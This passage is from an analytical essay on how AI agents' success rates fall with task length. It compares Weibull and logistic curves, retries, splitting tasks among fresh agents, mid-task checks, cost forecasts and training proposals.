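The success curve describes a task picked at random from those of a given length, so its predictions for long tasks don't depend on why it flattens. Ord concluded from Hamilton's fits that agents do better on tasks longer than T50 than his own half-life model implied, and he recommended the Weibull over the exponential for estimating 10% horizons. For an agent with a T50 of 12 hours, the 10% horizon is 40 hours with a constant hazard and 89 hours with a κ of 0.6. METR's logistic curve, with the matching slope of 0.83, gives 169 hours.

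The curves separate quickly from there.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Weibull, κ = 0.37 | Logistic, β = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × T50 | 18% | 30% | 38% | 32% |
| 10 × T50 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 13% |
| 100 × T50 | practically 0 | 0.002% | 2% | 2% |

For the same agent, a task 100 times as long as T50 is 1,200 hours, or thirty 40-hour weeks. The agent would complete about one in 59,000 such tasks if the Weibull with κ = 0.6 is right, one in 36 million if κ is 0.7, and about one in 47 if the logistic is right. At 2.5 times this agent's T50, about where METR's longest tasks end, the success rates predicted by the Weibull with κ = 0.6 and the logistic differ by only two percentage points.

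Older agents' results on long tasks could provide an easy check. GPT-4's T50 is about three and a half minutes, so METR's eight-hour tasks are more than 100 times as long. With about six runs on each of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1, the logistic with a slope of 0.83 predicts two or three successes in total, while the Weibull with κ = 0.6 predicts none. However, repeated runs of a task tend to have the same outcome, so a handful of successes could all come from one unusual task.

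The cause of the falling risk affects what a 2% success rate means for someone with a particular project. If all projects of that length are equally risky, each run has a 2% chance of success, and 50 runs have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. If projects differ in difficulty, most of the successes come from a few easy ones, and rerunning a hard one is unlikely to help.

Those easy projects would have to be very easy. In the earlier example, every task has a constant hazard and the hazards follow an exponential distribution. The agent then completes about 1% of tasks at 100 times T50, and the average hazard of the tasks it completes corresponds to a half-life of about 70 times T50, or 840 hours for the agent with a T50 of 12 hours. METR excludes work that splits trivially into pieces, which rules out the most obvious candidates. The true success rate at 100 times T50 could therefore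 be lower than a curve fitted to shorter tasks predicts.

Agents do seem able to complete some very long tasks, though. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, worked with METR to develop MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code and match its output exactly. Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours. Epoch AI estimates that this would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks, which is roughly 7 to 57 times the T50 that METR gave Opus 4.6. With that T50 and a κ of 0.6, the chance of success would be 12% if the task takes an engineer 2 weeks and 0.04% if it takes 17.

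One success isn't enough to test the curve, and the model may have seen the original program in training. But Opus 4.7 also leads the benchmark with a score of 56%, according to the news site The Decoder. Every model still fails the most complex programs. Rebuilding a program gives an agent an exact target to check its work against, so these tasks may be unusually easy for their length. A success rate for "tasks that take a month" therefore depends heavily on which tasks are chosen.

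### Is a run that has come far more likely to finish?

Under the prefix assumption, an agent with a κ of 0.6 that has worked for its first T50 without a fatal error has a 70% chance of working for another T50 without one, even if the risk doesn't fall during any individual task. As in the example of file conversions and bug hunts, survival is evidence that the task is easy, but only for a supervisor who doesn't already know how hard it is.

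The table compares two supervisors, both watching an agent with a κ of 0.6 that has just reached T50. One knows nothing about the task except its length. The other knows from experience that the agent had a 50% chance of getting this far.

| Within-task shape k | Chance of another T50, difficulty unknown | Chance of another T50, difficulty known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (risk falls) | 70% | 70% |
| 1 (risk constant) | 70% | 50% |
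| 2 (risk rises) | 70% | 12.5% |

In the bottom row, doubling the length of the work quadruples the total hazard, so the second half has three times the hazard of the first. The supervisor who knows the task should expect the run to fail, while the one who doesn't should be fairly confident that it will succeed.

The effect of restarting also depends on which explanation is correct. If the risk falls because the agent has learned about the task during the run, a fresh run loses that advantage. But if the run has lasted because the task is easy, the task will be easy for a fresh run too.

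All these percentages apply only to runs whose work so far is sound, and an agent that is still working may have made a fatal mistake hours earlier. In the annotated coding runs, the first visible sign of trouble typically appeared several steps after the decisive error. If every run continues to the end whether or not it has gone wrong, and nobody checks the work at T50, then with a κ of 0.6 a run still going at T50 has only a 35% chance of completing a task twice that long, because half the runs have already gone wrong. A check at T50 that catches half of the spoiled runs raises the chance for the remaining runs to 47%, and one that catches 90% raises it to 64%.

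Checking an agent's work partway through a task can matter more than the Weibull shape parameter, κ. An agent with a constant hazard has a 50% chance of finishing once the first half of its work has passed a perfect check, compared with 35% for an unchecked agent with a κ of 0.6.

### Handing a task to fresh agents

Suppose a team cuts a long task into n equal pieces and gives each piece to an agent that starts from scratch. If a single agent would accumulate a total hazard H over the whole task, with within-task shape k, then one piece carries a hazard of H/n^k. There are n pieces, so the total becomes

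n × H/n^k = n^(1−k) × H

and a success probability of p becomes p raised to the power n^(1−k). With a constant hazard the exponent is 1, and splitting changes nothing. With k below one, each new agent starts again at the risky beginning, and with k above one, each new agent avoids the risky end.

For a task that a single agent completes half the time, four fresh agents succeed

- 30% of the time if k is 0.6
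- 50% of the time if k is 1
- 84% of the time if k is 2.

The gain in the last case is smaller for a task picked at random, because splitting a task makes little difference if it is trivial or hopeless for the agent. If κ is 0.6 and k is 2, four fresh agents complete 63% of random tasks of length T50, up from 50% for a single agent.

The calculation assumes that each agent passes on everything the next one needs, which is easier for some kinds of work than others. With k = 2, the four agents still do better than one if each of the three handovers spoils the work less than 16% of the time. With a constant hazard, any loss at a handover makes splitting the task worse than using one agent.

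It also assumes that nobody checks the pieces. Checks change the result completely, because a failure then ruins one piece instead of the whole task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh agent that saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.

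Several agents answered each step independently, and the system accepted the first answer to lead every other by three votes. It threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), because these were wrong more often. The system ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, and completed the puzzle without an error.

At an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly what Meyerson and colleagues found for short answers, a single agent per move would have essentially no chance of getting through a million moves. Voting makes errors much rarer. If errors are independent and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance of accepting a wrong move with a lead of k votes (k here is a number of votes, not the Weibull shape parameter) is about (1/1,000)^k. With a lead of three votes, that chance is one in a billion, and the whole puzzle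 succeeds 99.9% of the time. Giving each agent more moves would quickly make voting expensive, because two agents rarely produce exactly the same long sequence. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

The gain came from correcting errors at every step, which took little compute, rather than from escaping a rising risk, since the error rate per move hardly changed with more disks. The puzzle suits the method unusually well because the position of the disks contains everything the next agent needs to know and the researchers supplied the strategy. An agent that takes over a half-finished debugging job also needs to know what its predecessor tried and why it didn't work.

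### A forecast built on falling risk

In posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Margot Stakenborg applied the Weibull model to the cost of running agents. Stakenborg first used Ord's half-life in *Agent Economics* (2026), then updated the model a day later with Hamilton's results and a κ of 0.7. In the model, the cost of one success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. The updated version assumes that an agent takes 80 steps, at $0.22 each, for every hour the task would take a human, so an attempt costs $17.60 per hour of task length. A person paid $150 an hour also reviews each attempt for a fifth of the task's length, which adds $30 per hour of task length.

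Without the review costs, an agent with a T50 of five hours stops being cheaper than a human at about 16 hours with a constant hazard, and at about 24 hours with a κ of 0.7. For an 80-hour task, the agent costs about 7,700 times as much as the human with a constant hazard, and about 15 times as much with a κ of 0.7. The shape therefore has only a modest effect on the break-even length, because the enormous differences in cost occur on tasks that would go to a human anyway.

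Stakenborg also forecast when agents could carry out month-long plans, meaning 160 hours of human work. If T50 is five hours in February 2026 and doubles every seven months, the success rate on such plans passes 10% in July 2027, 25% in March 2028 and 50% in January 2029.

The last date is when T50 reaches 160 hours, so it doesn't depend on κ. It depends on the starting point, which now looks too low, and the pace, which now looks too slow. METR estimated a T50 of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that same February, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days with TH1.1 and 109 days with TH1.0. From 12 hours, those rates would bring T50 to 160 hours between January and March 2027. That is a long way to extrapolate from tasks of at most 30 hours, especially as METR's tasks are self-contained and month-long projects usually involve other people.

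The earlier dates also depend on the choice of curve. With a T50 of five hours, a month-long plan has a 0.04% chance of success under the Weibull and a 3.4% chance under the logistic curve with the same slope at T50. To reach 10%, the agent needs a T50 of 29 hours under the Weibull and 17 hours under the logistic. At Stakenborg's pace, T50 takes between five and six months to grow from 17 to 29 hours.

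The conclusions about retries and teamwork, unlike those above, require the risk to fall within a task. Stakenborg considers an agent with a T50 of 40 hours that attempts a 160-hour plan to set itself up in business. It succeeds 16% of the time, so ten attempts should give an 83% chance of at least one success. Dividing the plan among ten fresh agents, each doing 16 hours, gives only a 2.6% chance of success. Stakenborg concludes that a group of agents can't overcome the limit set by κ, and that a single agent does better by trying again.

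Both figures depend on the outcomes being independent, as they would be if all plans of that length were equally hard. If some plans are harder than others, a plan that an agent has failed nine times is probably a hard one, and the pieces of a hard plan are probably all hard. The table keeps κ at 0.7 and uses Hougaard's distribution for the differences in difficulty between plans.

| Within-task shape k | At least one success in ten attempts at the same plan | Ten fresh agents, 16 hours each |
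|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (risk falls) | 83% | 2.6% |
| 1 (risk constant) | 56% | 16% |
| 2 (risk rises) | 34% | 44% |

If the risk rises with a k of 2, close to Zhao's estimates for several leading agents, the conclusion reverses. Splitting the task among ten fresh agents then works better than making ten full attempts and takes a tenth of the total work, provided that the handovers go smoothly.

The cost estimates have the same weakness. Dividing by the success rate is correct for a company that has many tasks, tries each one once and keeps whatever works. A company that needs one particular task done will pay more on average. If each task has a constant hazard, and the hazards vary across tasks according to an exponential distribution, a task half as long as T50 takes 2 attempts on average, instead of the 1.5 found by dividing by the success rate. At T50 and beyond, the expected number of attempts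 is infinite because the average includes too many tasks that the agent almost never completes, though in practice the company would give up on those.

Even with falling risk, splitting a long task is cheaper by Stakenborg's own figures if someone checks the pieces. For an agent with a T50 of 40 hours, an 80-hour task costs about $11,700 as a single job and about $5,100 as eight reviewed jobs of ten hours each. The argument against dividing a plan among fresh agents compares unchecked pieces with repeated attempts at the whole plan, which also require someone who can recognise a success.

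### Training agents to become safer as they work

Hamilton proposed training agents to reduce their risk of failure as a task goes on, because making models larger seems to lower only the overall level of risk.

If κ describes the risk within tasks, lowering it could bring a large gain. For an agent with a T50 of 12 hours and a κ of 0.7, training that lowered κ to 0.5 without changing the total risk in the first hour would raise T50 to 32 hours. Halving the hazard throughout would give the same T50, but lowering κ would help more with tasks longer than 32 hours and less with shorter ones.

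| | Before training | Shape lowered to 0.5 | Hazard halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| T50 | 12 hours | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| Success on 100-hour tasks | 5% | 30% | 22% |
| Failure on six-minute tasks | 2.4% | 3.8% | 1.2% |

The steeper fall makes the agent more reliable than before on very long projects but less reliable on short jobs. Training that lowered the risk late in a task without raising it in the first few minutes would avoid the loss of reliability on short jobs, but the resulting curve would no longer be a Weibull curve.

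If κ reflects the mix of tasks, it is a poor training target. In the example of file conversions and bug hunts, halving the failure risk on bug hunts raises success on two-hour tasks from 34% to 40%, but it also raises κ from 0.77 to 0.91. Halving the risk on conversions instead lowers κ to 0.72. A developer who aimed for a lower κ would therefore improve the agent at conversions, which it already does well, and neglect bug hunts, its main weakness. Neither change would make the risk fall during a task.

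Hamilton's proposal then becomes the more ordinary advice that developers should identify the kinds of task with the highest risk and improve the agent on those, and that users should learn to recognise them in advance.

Stakenborg argues that κ will stay near 0.7 until agents can learn during a task, as people do, and that κ is therefore the number to watch for signs of dangerous autonomy. The same ambiguity affects this argument. An agent that could learn this way might well have a lower κ, but κ would also fall if an agent improved mainly on easy kinds of task, or if it kept making careless mistakes on short tasks while getting better at long ones.

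If the risk rises within tasks, the first aim would be to stop it rising. For an agent with a T50 of 12 hours and a k of 2, holding the hazard at its first-hour average would extend T50 to 144 hours. Shorter contexts, reminders of the correct state and fresh agents might do this, and the first two have already helped in simple experiments. These methods would help much less if k is high only because longer tasks are harder from the start.

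Training agents to notice and repair their own errors is worthwhile in all these cases, because a repaired error doesn't end the run. To find out whether such training also makes the risk fall as a task goes on, a developer would need to compare how often agents recover from similar errors planted early and late in the same task.
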